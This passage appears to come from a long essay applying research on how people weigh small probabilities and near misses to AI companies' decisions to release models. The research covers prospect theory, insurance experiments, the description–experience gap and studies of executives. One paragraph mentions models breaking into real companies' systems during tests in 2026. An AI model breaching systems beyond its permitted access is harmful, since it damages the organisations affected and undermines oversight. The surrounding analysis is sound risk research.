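There were already reasons to doubt that figure. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, and in 1992 they repeated that people may neglect very small probabilities. Their weighting formula fits the data reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and 0.3% is far outside that range. The lowest probability they tested was 1%, and only two of the gambles at that probability involved losses. The median student would pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, one and a half times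 the expected loss, but $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, three and a half times the expected loss. With only 25 students, the difference between those ratios may be noise, but it shows how little evidence there is for the formula near zero.

In an earlier set of experiments, people bought more insurance against common, small losses than against rare, large ones. For *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), Paul Slovic and four colleagues asked people to imagine drawing balls from a series of urns. In one urn, one ball in 1,000 was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In another, 250 of the 1,000 balls were blue, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. Insurance always cost one point, the same as the expected loss. With the 1992 parameters, insurance would be worth 4.4 points for the first urn and about one point for the second, which predicts the opposite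 preference.

The researchers offered two explanations. The first is that each additional point lost matters less than the one before. Prospect theory includes this effect, but with an exponent of 0.88 it is far too weak to offset the extra weight given to small probabilities. The second is that people do not protect themselves against a loss whose probability falls below some threshold. When Slovic and colleagues looked back on these experiments in 1985, they found the second explanation understandable, because people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and cannot worry about every unlikely hazard. This reasoning applies less well to an AI company, which employs people specifically to worry about catastrophe, though its chief executive must also attend to many other problems.

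Later experimenters got conflicting results. Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as losses per thousand. The table shows what the students chose when insurance cost exactly the expected loss, and what that insurance would be worth to someone with the 1992 parameters.

| Chance of loss | Value of insurance, as a multiple of its price | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
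|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.4 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 3.0 | 59% |
| 1% | 2.6 | 57% |
| 5% | 1.7 | 42% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 37% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 28% |

These students insured more often against rare, large losses, as prospect theory predicts, but 40% of them still turned down insurance that should have been worth more than four times its price. Theil concludes that the earlier preference for insuring small losses came from the unusual format of the questions. Other researchers, whom Theil cites, found that the order of the questions could also matter. Their participants preferred to insure against rare, large losses when the questions came one at a time in mixed order, but most showed no clear preference when the questions came together in order of probability.

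Another experiment used real money. Participants earned $60 in a general-knowledge quiz and then faced 18 gambles. They knew that only one gamble would count and that it could cost them some or all of the money. When the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up stayed the same, they bought more insurance against less likely losses. The experimenters concluded that if people underinsure against real disasters, the low probability cannot be the only reason.

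A much larger experiment found the opposite. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,730 people chose between lotteries and then decided how much of a possible loss to insure. Their lottery choices were much as prospect theory predicts, with most people overweighting small probabilities and the median person giving losses 2.7 times the weight of gains. But when the researchers used these choices to predict how much insurance each person would buy, all 17 of the models they tried, including versions of prospect theory, did worse than random guesses. The models implied that people would insure at least as large a share of an unlikely loss as of a likely one, but people insured more when the loss was likely. If prospect theory can't use lottery choices to predict insurance choices at similar stakes in the same experiment,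 its predictions about AI releases deserve little confidence.

People may also respond to very small probabilities so differently that an average describes few of them. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the bids formed two clusters. Some people bid nothing, and others bid far more than the expected loss of four cents. A second experiment with a 1% chance of losing $40 produced the same split, which persisted over 50 rounds. This split may help explain the conflicting results, because a small change in wording or stakes could move people from one cluster to the other and shift the average from above the expected loss to below it, or the reverse.

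*Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* reports a less sharp split. When researchers told participants the probability and cost of a hurricane, 63% made choices consistent with expected utility theory, which weights each outcome by its stated probability. The researchers could not tell whether these participants actually reasoned that way.

This split would matter more in an industry than in a laboratory experiment, because one developer is enough to release a dangerous model. If each of five developers independently has a one in four chance of treating a 0.1% risk as zero, the chance that at least one does so is 76%. The effect resembles the winner's curse, but it can occur even if all five accept the same estimate of the risk.

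Better estimates may have only a limited effect on decisions. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, some exact and some vague. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay and those who would pay offered more, but making a vague probability a thousand times higher hardly changed the amounts. Sunstein (2002) cites a similar finding by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that differences in probability matter relatively little once a danger arouses strong emotion. If a safety team lowers its estimate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the change may therefore have little effect on an executive who had already dismissed the risk or was already frightened by it.

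How a team presents the risk may have more effect. Slovic and colleagues give the example of a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year, which has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. In their laboratory experiments, people were more interested in insurance when the risk was described over a longer period. They also found that people were more favourable to wearing a seat belt when they considered the risk of dying over a lifetime of driving, about 1%, than when they considered the risk on a single trip, about one in 3.5 million. An AI company could likewise present a 0.1% risk per release as a 9.5% risk over 100 independent releases, which people are less likely to dismiss as too small to worry about.

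Describing delay as insurance might also help. *Exaggerated Risk* cites several studies in which people were more cautious when a choice was described as insurance than when the same choice was described as a gamble.

### From lotteries to extinction

The largest loss in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was $400, and it was hypothetical. The company in the example has more than a billion times as much to lose. Higher stakes do not necessarily make people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and the students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value. But they could only win money, and no experimenter could ethically expose people to a ruinous loss.

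Tversky and Kahneman also expect people to be cautious about unlikely losses only "provided the outcomes are not extreme". The exponent in the value formula has a large effect on extreme losses. The $100 trillion of damage in the example is 200 times the company's value, but the formula makes it only about 106 times as bad. Something like this may happen with deaths. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people can be strongly averse to mass deaths and still know that a plane crash that kills 500 moves them no more than one that kills 300. But some people may regard extinction as worse than any finite loss, in which case no exponent would describe their choices. Experiments with money can't show which response is more common among AI developers.

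In the insurance experiments, people who turned down insurance risked their own money or points, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on others. Prospect theory can include that harm only if someone first specifies how much the developer cares about it, and lottery choices provide no evidence about that.

Participants who are told an exact probability also have no reason to dispute it, whereas AI developers have to rely on estimates that their colleagues may reject. Vague probabilities made people more willing to pay for insurance, which suggests that this uncertainty could make developers more cautious. But Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which people preferred betting on uncertain events in their own field to betting on a chance device, even though the device's probability was matched and known exactly. Developers are experts on the systems they build, so they may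 be more comfortable than outsiders with a vague risk from their own model.

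## Experiments in which people learn the risk from experience

Participants in the insurance experiments usually read a probability and then chose. AI developers also see what happens after each release, and they have not yet seen a catastrophe. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have compared decisions from description with decisions from experience. People who read the odds often choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it is, while people who learn the odds from experience often choose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

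### Sampling and repeated choice

Experimenters use two main designs. In the sampling design, a participant sees two buttons on a screen. Each press shows one outcome drawn at random from that button's hidden payoffs. Pressing costs nothing, and participants can continue for as long as they like before making a single choice for real money. In the feedback design, every press counts, so participants learn while winning or losing, often for hundreds of rounds. *Description- versus experience-based choice* distinguishes two versions of this design. With partial feedback, people see only the result of the button they pressed, and with full feedback they also see what the other button would have paid.

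Testing a model before release is like sampling, except that it takes time and money. A series of releases is more like partial feedback, because each one has real consequences and the company never finds out what would have happened if it had waited.

Greg Barron and Ido Erev used the feedback design in 2003. In one of their problems, one button always paid 3, and the other had an 80% chance of paying 4. Participants chose the riskier button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky described a choice with the same odds to people in 1979, only 20% took the risk. Another of Barron and Erev's problems is closer to a release decision. One button always lost 3, and the other had a 10% chance of losing 32. Participants chose the second button 60% of the time, even though it lost slightly more on average (3.2 per press).

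Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, these people learned the odds from experience and chose many times. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) separated the effects of these two differences by using the sampling design, in which people make only one real choice per problem. Of 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel, half read descriptions of the gambles and half sampled them. The table shows the share who took the gamble in the four problems that offered a sure alternative.

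| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the less likely outcome mattered less. In the first row that outcome is a large loss, so sampling made the gamble more popular. In the second row it is the 20% chance of losing nothing, so sampling made the gamble less popular. The results closely matched Barron and Erev's, which suggests that experience rather than repetition causes the effect.

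Each percentage comes from only 25 students, and a 10% chance is far larger than the probabilities that AI developers discuss. The least likely outcome in the experiment was winning 32, which had a 2.5% chance. Among students who read the odds, 64% preferred that gamble to a 25% chance of winning 3, compared with 12% of those who sampled.

### The size of the gap

Later experiments found a smaller gap on average. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined results from more than 6,000 people who made over 70,000 choices. They considered only the sampling design. The groups differed by 9.7 percentage points in how often they chose the option that underweighting the rare event would favour. The share of choices that agreed with prospect theory, using the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman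 estimated in 1992, was also 13.4 points lower among people who had sampled.

The gap depends a lot on the type of problem. When people chose between a gamble and a sure outcome, it was about 20 points and grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, the gap almost disappeared on the first measure and was much smaller on the second. A developer who expects a predictable loss from delay faces the first type of problem. A developer who fears that a rival will use the delay to release something worse is choosing between two risks, so the gap should be smaller, judging by these experiments.

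Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying people according to their choices changed the gap, but the gap shrank somewhat as participants worked through more problems.

### Why rare losses lose their influence

The largest cause is that people stop sampling before they have seen every possible outcome. The median participant in the meta-analysis drew 20 times from the two options together, or 14 times when one was a sure thing. In 36% of cases, participants missed at least one possible outcome.

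In a small sample, people are more likely to see a rare event too seldom than too often. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10% chance. That outcome should appear twice on average, but 392 people would see it once or never and 323 would see it more than twice. The imbalance grows as events get rarer and samples get smaller. Seeing the event too seldom also affected the students' choices between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. All 12 who had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

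Competition can shorten the search drastically. In a study by Phillips and colleagues, which the meta-analysis reviews, people drew a median of 18 times when alone and once when competing with someone else. If each draw has a 10% chance of showing a loss, the chance of never seeing the loss is 15% after 18 draws and 90% after one. The race models assume that competition makes developers accept more risk, but this result suggests that it could also leave them knowing less about the risk. Higher stakes lengthen the search. In another study, multiplying the payoffs by ten raised the median number of draws from 11 to 33.

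AI companies run far more tests than this before a release, so the problem of small samples applies more to their past releases than to their testing. But if a model behaves badly only in situations that the tests do not reproduce, repeating them a million times will not reveal it.

Recent outcomes may also count for more than earlier ones. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into two halves, the first half predicted 59% of final choices and the second half predicted 75%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few things a person saw, so giving recent outcomes more weight reduces its influence even in a long record. By the same reasoning, a recent accident should have too much influence for a while.

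The meta-analysis found this recency effect only when participants chose when to stop drawing. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, early and late outcomes predicted choices equally well. The difference may be because people stop once a run of good results has made one option look better. The last draws would then predict the choice even if people remembered every draw equally well. This could matter for AI companies because they usually decide for themselves when they have tested enough. A company that stops after an encouraging run of results will tend to overestimate the model's safety.

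Hanan Shteingart, Tal Neiman and Yonatan Loewenstein found in 2013 that the first outcome a person gets from an option has a disproportionate and lasting effect on later choices. They argued that this could account for much of the underweighting of rare events. Giving extra weight to first outcomes has the same effect as giving extra weight to recent ones, because the common outcome is the most likely at any point in the sequence. If each release carried a 1% risk, about 99 in 100 developers would succeed with their first release.

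People may also rely on a few remembered cases even when they have seen many more. Suppose someone has watched 100 rounds of a gamble, including five losses, and thinks back to five rounds at random before choosing. There is a 77% chance that none of the five was a loss, so this person would usually choose as if the gamble were safe, despite having seen an accurate sample of its outcomes. They might still state the frequency of losses correctly if asked. In several experiments that Wulff and colleagues cite, participants' estimates of how often they had seen each outcome were reasonably accurate, at least on average. People at an AI company could therefore estimate a risk accurately and still make decisions that don't reflect their estimate.

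### Is it only missing information?

Some psychologists doubt that experience changes how people weigh probabilities at all. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute the main objection to Craig Fox and Liat Hadar, who suggested in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap. Someone who never saw the loss of 32 has no reason to avoid the gamble, so choosing it reveals no bias. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* adds that the standard comparison changes both how people learn about a gamble and what they know about it. People who read a description know that it lists every outcome, whereas people who sample can never be sure they have seen them all.

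Sampling error clearly explains a large part of the gap but probably not all of it. Experimenters have reduced or removed the error in several ways, such as requiring 100 draws or describing to one person exactly what another had seen. The remaining gap ranged from 3.5 to 26 points across these experiments and averaged about 15. Wulff and colleagues also examined cases in which people saw outcomes at close to their true frequencies. A gap remained in five of the six problems for which they had enough data.

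The evidence is much less clear on how people weigh rare events they have seen. Of 32 analyses in the meta-analysis, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and the other six fell in between or were inconclusive. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) cites two analyses in which people overweighted rare events more after experiencing them than after reading about them. Underweighting and overweighting can occur together, because a person can overreact to a loss they have seen while ignoring one they have not. An AI company that had been through a serious accident might therefore become more cautious than the odds justify.

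What could be done about the gap depends on its cause. If developers are only missing information, a credible estimate of the risk should correct their choices. But if they rely on first impressions or a few remembered releases, they may accept the estimate and still act as if the risk were lower.

### When people have both the odds and a record

AI developers learn about risk from both description and experience, which Hertwig and Wulff (2021) call "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk" in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*.

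Repeated choices with known odds come closest to this position. Suppose people know that they can either lose 1 for certain or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same either way. At first people tend to prefer the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts. After fewer than five rounds with feedback, they prefer the gamble. They have learned nothing that should change their minds, because they already knew the odds, and there is a 77% chance that five rounds will pass without the loss.

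If developers behave the same way, a stated risk will influence their first few decisions more than later ones. In the worked example, leaders who overweighted a 0.1% chance of losing the company held back. After several uneventful releases, the same leaders might go ahead even though the estimate had not changed. The comparison is rough, since a company makes far fewer decisions than a participant, spends months on each, and would lose much more.

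Tiede and colleagues studied choices in which people read the odds of one option and sampled the other. They compare this to a patient who knows their usual medicine from experience and reads about a new one in a leaflet. In two experiments, participants weighed the outcomes and probabilities of both options in the same way and did not favour either source. Participants also tended to draw more often from the sampled option than people who had to sample both. A developer may be in this position if its finance staff can calculate the cost of a delay but its sense of the danger comes from past releases. The finding suggests that it would not automatically give the calculated cost more weight.

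Neither experiment shows what people do when a warning and a record conflict. The test that Roy-Stang and Davies proposed would address this directly.

Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors made good use of disease rates when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they received them as numbers. They suggest that something similar may cause disagreements about vaccines. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a particular vaccine. Doctors know the same figure, but few have seen a case. A safety researcher who works with risk estimates and an executive who has overseen dozens of uneventful releases might likewise accept the same probability but disagree about what to do.

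Seeing past outcomes can sometimes improve people's choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 360 Americans to choose between gambles, showing them either the odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. People came closer to maximizing expected value when they saw the lists. The study used only three pairs of gambles, but it suggests that a record can help when it is long enough to include the unlikely outcomes. The record of AI releases contains no catastrophe, so it cannot help this way.

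### What a clean record is worth

A clean record should still lower a developer's estimate of the risk if the developer is unsure of the true figure. Suppose every release carries an independent 1% risk of a failure that everyone would notice. Of 100 developers who each made 50 releases, about 61 would see no failures, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61. The other 39 would see at least one, a failure rate of 2% or more, so no developer's record would show the true rate of 1%.

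To find what 50 clean releases can rule out, we look for the risk p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05

The solution is about 5.8%. The developer can therefore rule out risks above roughly 6% with 95% confidence, but a risk of 1%, or even 5%, remains compatible with the record. Dividing three by the number of releases gives approximately the same limit. Ruling out a 1% risk takes 299 clean releases, and ruling out a 0.1% risk takes about 3,000. An industry that makes 30 releases a year would need about ten years to rule out the 1% risk and a century to rule out the 0.1% risk.

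Suppose a developer initially thinks a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk per release are equally likely. After 50 clean releases, it should lower the probability of the 1% risk from 50% to 39%. Its average estimate of the risk should fall from 0.55% to about 0.45%, so the clean releases justify only a little reassurance.

Even this calculation makes the developer's position look better than it is, because it assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the previous 50. Newer models are usually more capable, so the success of earlier ones is weaker evidence that the new ones are safe. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how each release turned out. Participants see the result of pressing a button immediately, but criminals might find a dangerous use for a model months after its release, and a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

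People also can't have past experience of a catastrophe that nobody survives. If each release carried a 10% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 of them. If it did survive, people would have the same record of no extinctions as people in a world with no risk. They could argue that such a high risk would probably have killed them, but philosophers disagree about how much this argument proves.

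In the sampling experiment, students who had seen the large loss at least as often as its probability implied were less willing to gamble than those who had seen it less often. Developers cannot become more careful by experiencing extinction, because everyone still making decisions will have seen only successes or smaller accidents.

The experiments do not show how people respond when a single loss would end everything, since participants could lose a few points and continue. In *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, Olschewski and colleagues (2023) say the tasks are simple because they were originally designed mostly for comparison with described gambles. People might rely less on a clean record if they knew that one loss would be final. Participants in the meta-analysis did search longer when losses were possible, but only by one or two draws.

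### When a lucky escape reassures people

Developers can also learn from near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not. Near misses should be especially useful for judging the risk of rare catastrophes because they reveal weaknesses without doing the full damage, but people often treat them as successes.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss, or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager whose mission was saved by luck similarly to the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. An organization that rates people this way will reward managers who take bad risks when luck prevents a failure.

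In a second set of experiments, participants made a risky decision themselves. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt the situation was less dangerous, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers suggest that the feeling comes from associations and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other. These participants resemble the executive who accepts the safety staff's 0.1% estimate but no longer worries about it.

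A developer loses a lot of information by counting a near miss as a success. Suppose a safeguard fails in either 1% or 20% of releases, and the developer considers both rates equally likely. When the safeguard fails, a catastrophe follows one time in ten, and otherwise luck prevents it. The risk of catastrophe per release is therefore either 0.1% or 2%, averaging 1.05%. Then the safeguard fails and no catastrophe follows. This is 20 times as likely if the failure rate is 20%, so the developer should now be 95% sure of the higher rate and raise its average risk estimate to 1.9%. If it records only that no catastrophe occurred, its estimate instead falls slightly, to 1.04%.

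A near miss can justify reassurance. If a second safeguard stopped the accident as its designers intended, the event is evidence that the safeguard works. The developer has to establish whether design or luck prevented the disaster, and the people responsible for the design have a reason to credit the design.

Similar results exist for natural disasters. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about past near misses can wrongly lower people's sense of the risk. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both members of the public and professional risk experts took fewer precautions after near misses involving floods or hurricanes. So expertise in risk may not protect an AI company's leaders from the same mistake.

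People don't always respond this way. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. A hurricane that turns away before reaching a town can look like proof that the town is safe. If people also hear about the harm it nearly caused, they are more likely to take precautions against the next one. Dillon thinks the interpretation mainly changes how dangerous the consequences seem, and may not change people's estimate of the probability.

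A harmless outcome does not always reduce caution. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave.

AI developers can interpret their own near misses in either way. In the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, for example, models broke into real companies' systems during tests. A developer could note that the damage was limited, or ask what a more capable model would have done with the same access. The experiments suggest that the second interpretation would make the developer more cautious, even if the facts and the estimated risk were the same.

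A whole company's behavior is harder to predict. Tinsley writes that organizations often fail to learn from near misses, sometimes because of bad leadership but also because of these more basic psychological tendencies. Most of the experiments studied individuals, while a release decision may involve engineers who saw an incident as a warning and executives who saw it as a success. Dillon says researchers have yet to establish which interpretation the group adopts when such people decide together.

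## Studies of executives, founders and officials

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public, but at an AI company, a chief executive usually has the final say on a release. Chief executives might treat small probabilities differently because unusual people get the job, because power changes their judgment, or because their pay rewards risk.

### Executives and students in the same experiment

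*Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?* (List and Mason, 2009) is the closest test. It compared 29 chief executives of coffee mills, recruited at a conference in Costa Rica, with 101 Costa Rican undergraduates. The executives first earned at least $100 in unrelated experiments, and the students at least $10, so that a loss would feel real. Everyone then chose one gamble from each of 40 pairs. An executive could lose $80, $30 or nothing, and a student $8, $3 or nothing. The chance of the worst loss was between 1% and 20% in nearly every gamble. One pair, drawn at random, counted for real money.

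In one pair, option A carried a 5% chance of losing $80 and a 35% chance of losing $30. Option B cut the chance of the $80 loss to 1% but raised the chance of the $30 loss to 49%. The expected loss is $14.50 for A and $15.50 for B, so a person who chooses B loses a dollar more on average in exchange for a smaller chance of the worst outcome.

If someone weights outcomes by their stated probabilities, the value they place on a gamble falls in a straight line as the worst loss becomes more likely. List and Mason allowed for a curve by adding squares and cubes of the probabilities to their model. These terms were large for both groups, so neither group behaved as expected utility theory requires. They fitted a general curve rather than prospect theory's formula, so their results do not give a decision weight for a 1% risk.

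A safeguard that halves a 10% chance of the worst loss, replacing an $80 loss with a $30 one half the time, saves $2.50 on average. From their results, the researchers estimated that both executives and students would pay $1.70 for it. Halving a 5% chance saves $1.25 on average, and both groups would pay $1.35. They therefore valued protection more, relative to its average benefit, when the loss was rarer. Prospect theory also predicts this, but even for the rarer loss they would pay only 8% more than the average benefit.

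The main difference List and Mason report between executives and students is that executives became more averse to risk as the extreme outcomes became more likely. At low probabilities, which are what a release decision involves, executives were a little less cautious than students. When the chance of the worst loss was below about 15%, they generally accepted an increase in it for a slightly smaller improvement in their chance of losing nothing than students did.

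According to the published coefficients, however, both executives and students would rather face a 5% chance of the worst loss than a 1% chance, even with no better chance of losing nothing. Hardly anyone could want that. In 37 of the 40 pairs, the option printed on the left had a 5% chance of the worst loss, so a habit of circling the left-hand option would look like a preference for 5% risks. Both groups saw the same layout, so the experiment is still reasonable evidence that executives choose much as students do, but it is poor evidence of how much weight either group gives to a 1% risk.

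Working with risk every day does not necessarily make people more consistent either. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List (2005) offered a series of favourable bets to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. People usually bet less when they see the result of every round than when they see several rounds combined, because they notice more losses. The traders showed this effect more strongly than the students.

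### Politicians and the public

*Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) found that the choices of Dutch members of parliament broadly followed prospect theory. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to members of the public. The wording of a risky choice strongly affected the politicians' decisions. The politicians were also more inclined than the public to keep an existing policy, and to put more money into a failing project because they had already spent a lot on it.

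Those last two tendencies could matter at an AI company that has spent billions of dollars training a model and announced plans to release it. Releasing the model is both the existing plan and the way to avoid wasting the money. But the politicians were making hypothetical choices about public policy, and none of them stood to make a lot of money.

Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) is the broadest comparison, combining 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Kertzer concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes differ, much of the gap comes from elites' demographic traits, such as education and sex, rather than from expertise gained in office. Few of these experiments concerned tiny probabilities of disaster, but the findings make it harder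 to dismiss a laboratory result simply because the participants were ordinary people.

### How managers think about risk

Managers seldom receive exact probabilities for possible outcomes, and they may not want them. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) compared decision theory with studies of how executives understand risk and concluded that managers are "quite insensitive to estimates of the probabilities of possible outcomes". Managers know the rule of weighting outcomes by their probabilities but don't use it, and by "risk" they mostly mean how bad the bad outcomes could be.

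Later work supports this description. The 700 managers surveyed for Shapira's *Risk Taking* tended to imagine scenarios rather than estimate probabilities, and cared a great deal about staying in control and avoiding especially dangerous results. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes an experiment in which only 22% of participants asked about probabilities when evaluating risky business decisions. In another group, which received precise probabilities, fewer than 20% mentioned probability when explaining their thinking aloud.

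An executive who thinks this way might respond almost identically to a 0.1% and a 1% chance of catastrophe. The decision would depend on whether the executive considers a catastrophe plausible. If so, the scale of the harm is a strong argument for delay even at a very low probability; otherwise, the executive may ignore the risk. A safety team might then have more influence by explaining step by step how a model could escape its developer's control than by refining its estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

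March and Shapira also found that managers' decisions depend heavily on which performance target they focus on. An AI executive might choose differently when focused on a revenue forecast, a rival's benchmark score or a safety threshold. Falling short of a target can make a gamble attractive. Wehrung, in *Risk Taking over Gains and Losses*, asked experienced oil and gas executives for the lowest price at which their company should sell its share of an exploration venture. When every possible outcome was a loss, more of them sought risk than avoided it, as prospect theory predicts. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that executives who see delay as a loss can be tempted to gamble.

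March and Shapira report that managers distinguish sharply between gambling, where the odds are fixed, and taking risks, where they expect to improve the odds through skill and effort. AI executives have some grounds for this expectation, because a company can test a model further, add safeguards, or switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But skill offers little protection against a danger that nobody has noticed. The expectation also gives an executive a reason to discount any estimate from the safety staff, much as NASA's managers put the odds of losing a space shuttle far below their engineers' figures.

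### Who reaches the top

Chief executives' overconfidence is easier to document than their attitude to catastrophe. Malmendier and Tate measured it from executives' personal finances in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) and *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008). Chief executives often receive options to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. Their jobs and reputations already depend on the company, so it is usually prudent to exercise valuable options early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified executives who kept holding such options as overconfident about their company's future. These executives had about 65% higher odds of making an acquisition, and investors reacted worse to their deals. On average, they did not earn unusual profits by holding the options, which counts against the explanation that they knew good news early.

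This is evidence that some executives overestimate their companies' potential gains, but it does not show that they underestimate disasters. Overestimating gains alone can affect a release decision, because an executive who imagines twice the true gain will accept about twice the risk.

Several AI companies are led by founders, who seem a more obvious case of risk-seeking. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Åstebro, Herz and colleagues, 2014) reviews evidence that people start businesses and persist with them even though the returns are low for the risk involved. It finds some support for three explanations: founders may mind risk less than other people, overestimate their chances, or enjoy running their own company enough to accept less money. None of the three explains everything.

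These explanations have different consequences for AI. A founder who tolerates risk might accept the 0.1% estimate and release anyway, so better information would not help. An overconfident founder misjudges the probability and might reconsider after seeing convincing evidence. A founder who loves the work may have no unusual attitude to catastrophe, apart from a strong wish to keep the company going.

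Surveys and paid experiments also differ somewhat in what they show about founders' attitudes to risk. *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* (Kerr, 2019) surveyed people at four sites of an innovation and coworking centre. Founders reported the greatest tolerance of risk, even in small gambles, and the strongest belief that they control what happens to them. Chief executives who had not founded their companies typically fell between founders and employees on personality traits. *Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2015) describes a large experiment with entrepreneurs, managers and employees. The entrepreneurs again described themselves as less averse to risk, but when real money was at stake, they differed mainly in being more willing to risk losses.

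A small difference in loss aversion could change a release decision. In the earlier worked example, the leaders held back at a 0.1% risk of losing the company because they gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. If they had given losses less than about twice the weight of gains, they would have released. With no loss aversion, their break-even risk would be about 0.27%, three times the original 0.09%. The calculation is open to the same doubts as prospect theory's treatment of tiny probabilities, but it shows that founders could decide differently from the median student without being reckless.

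Leaders might also be more willing to take risks because of the kind of people who seek power. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people with a strong desire to dominate others were more likely to take risks and to expect good results from them. If such people are also more likely to become chief executives, which the study does not show, companies will end up with leaders who take more risks, even if the job itself doesn't change them.

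### What power does to judgment

Some psychologists argue that the job does change people. The best-known evidence comes from *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006), which reported five studies. People who generally felt powerful were more optimistic about risks, and so were people whom the researchers had made to feel powerful. In one study, they were more willing to have unprotected sex. In another, they revealed more of their interests during a negotiation, which could have helped the other side. The effect came from optimism about the risk, not from greater confidence in their own abilities. It was weaker among powerful people who felt responsible.

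In a related experiment on control, Fast, Gruenfeld and colleagues let participants choose whether to roll a die themselves (reported by Stanford GSB, 2008). Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58% of the low-power group, though no one can influence a fair die. If running a company has the same effect, a chief executive may overestimate how much their personal attention makes a release safer.

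The press release on Newswise for Anderson and Galinsky's paper extended the findings to chief executives and heads of state, but the participants were students. Researchers usually make participants feel powerful by asking them to recall a time when they had power. This can reveal the experiment's purpose, and participants may then act as they think a powerful person should.

Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, tested this concern with 1,633 people online. Some recalled a time when they had power. Others were given real power over fellow participants by deciding how to divide lottery tickets among five people while an observer watched. Everyone then rated their willingness to take risks and played two games for money. In one game, they pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing that round's earnings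 if it burst. In the other, they chose between a sure payment and an even chance of winning $7.

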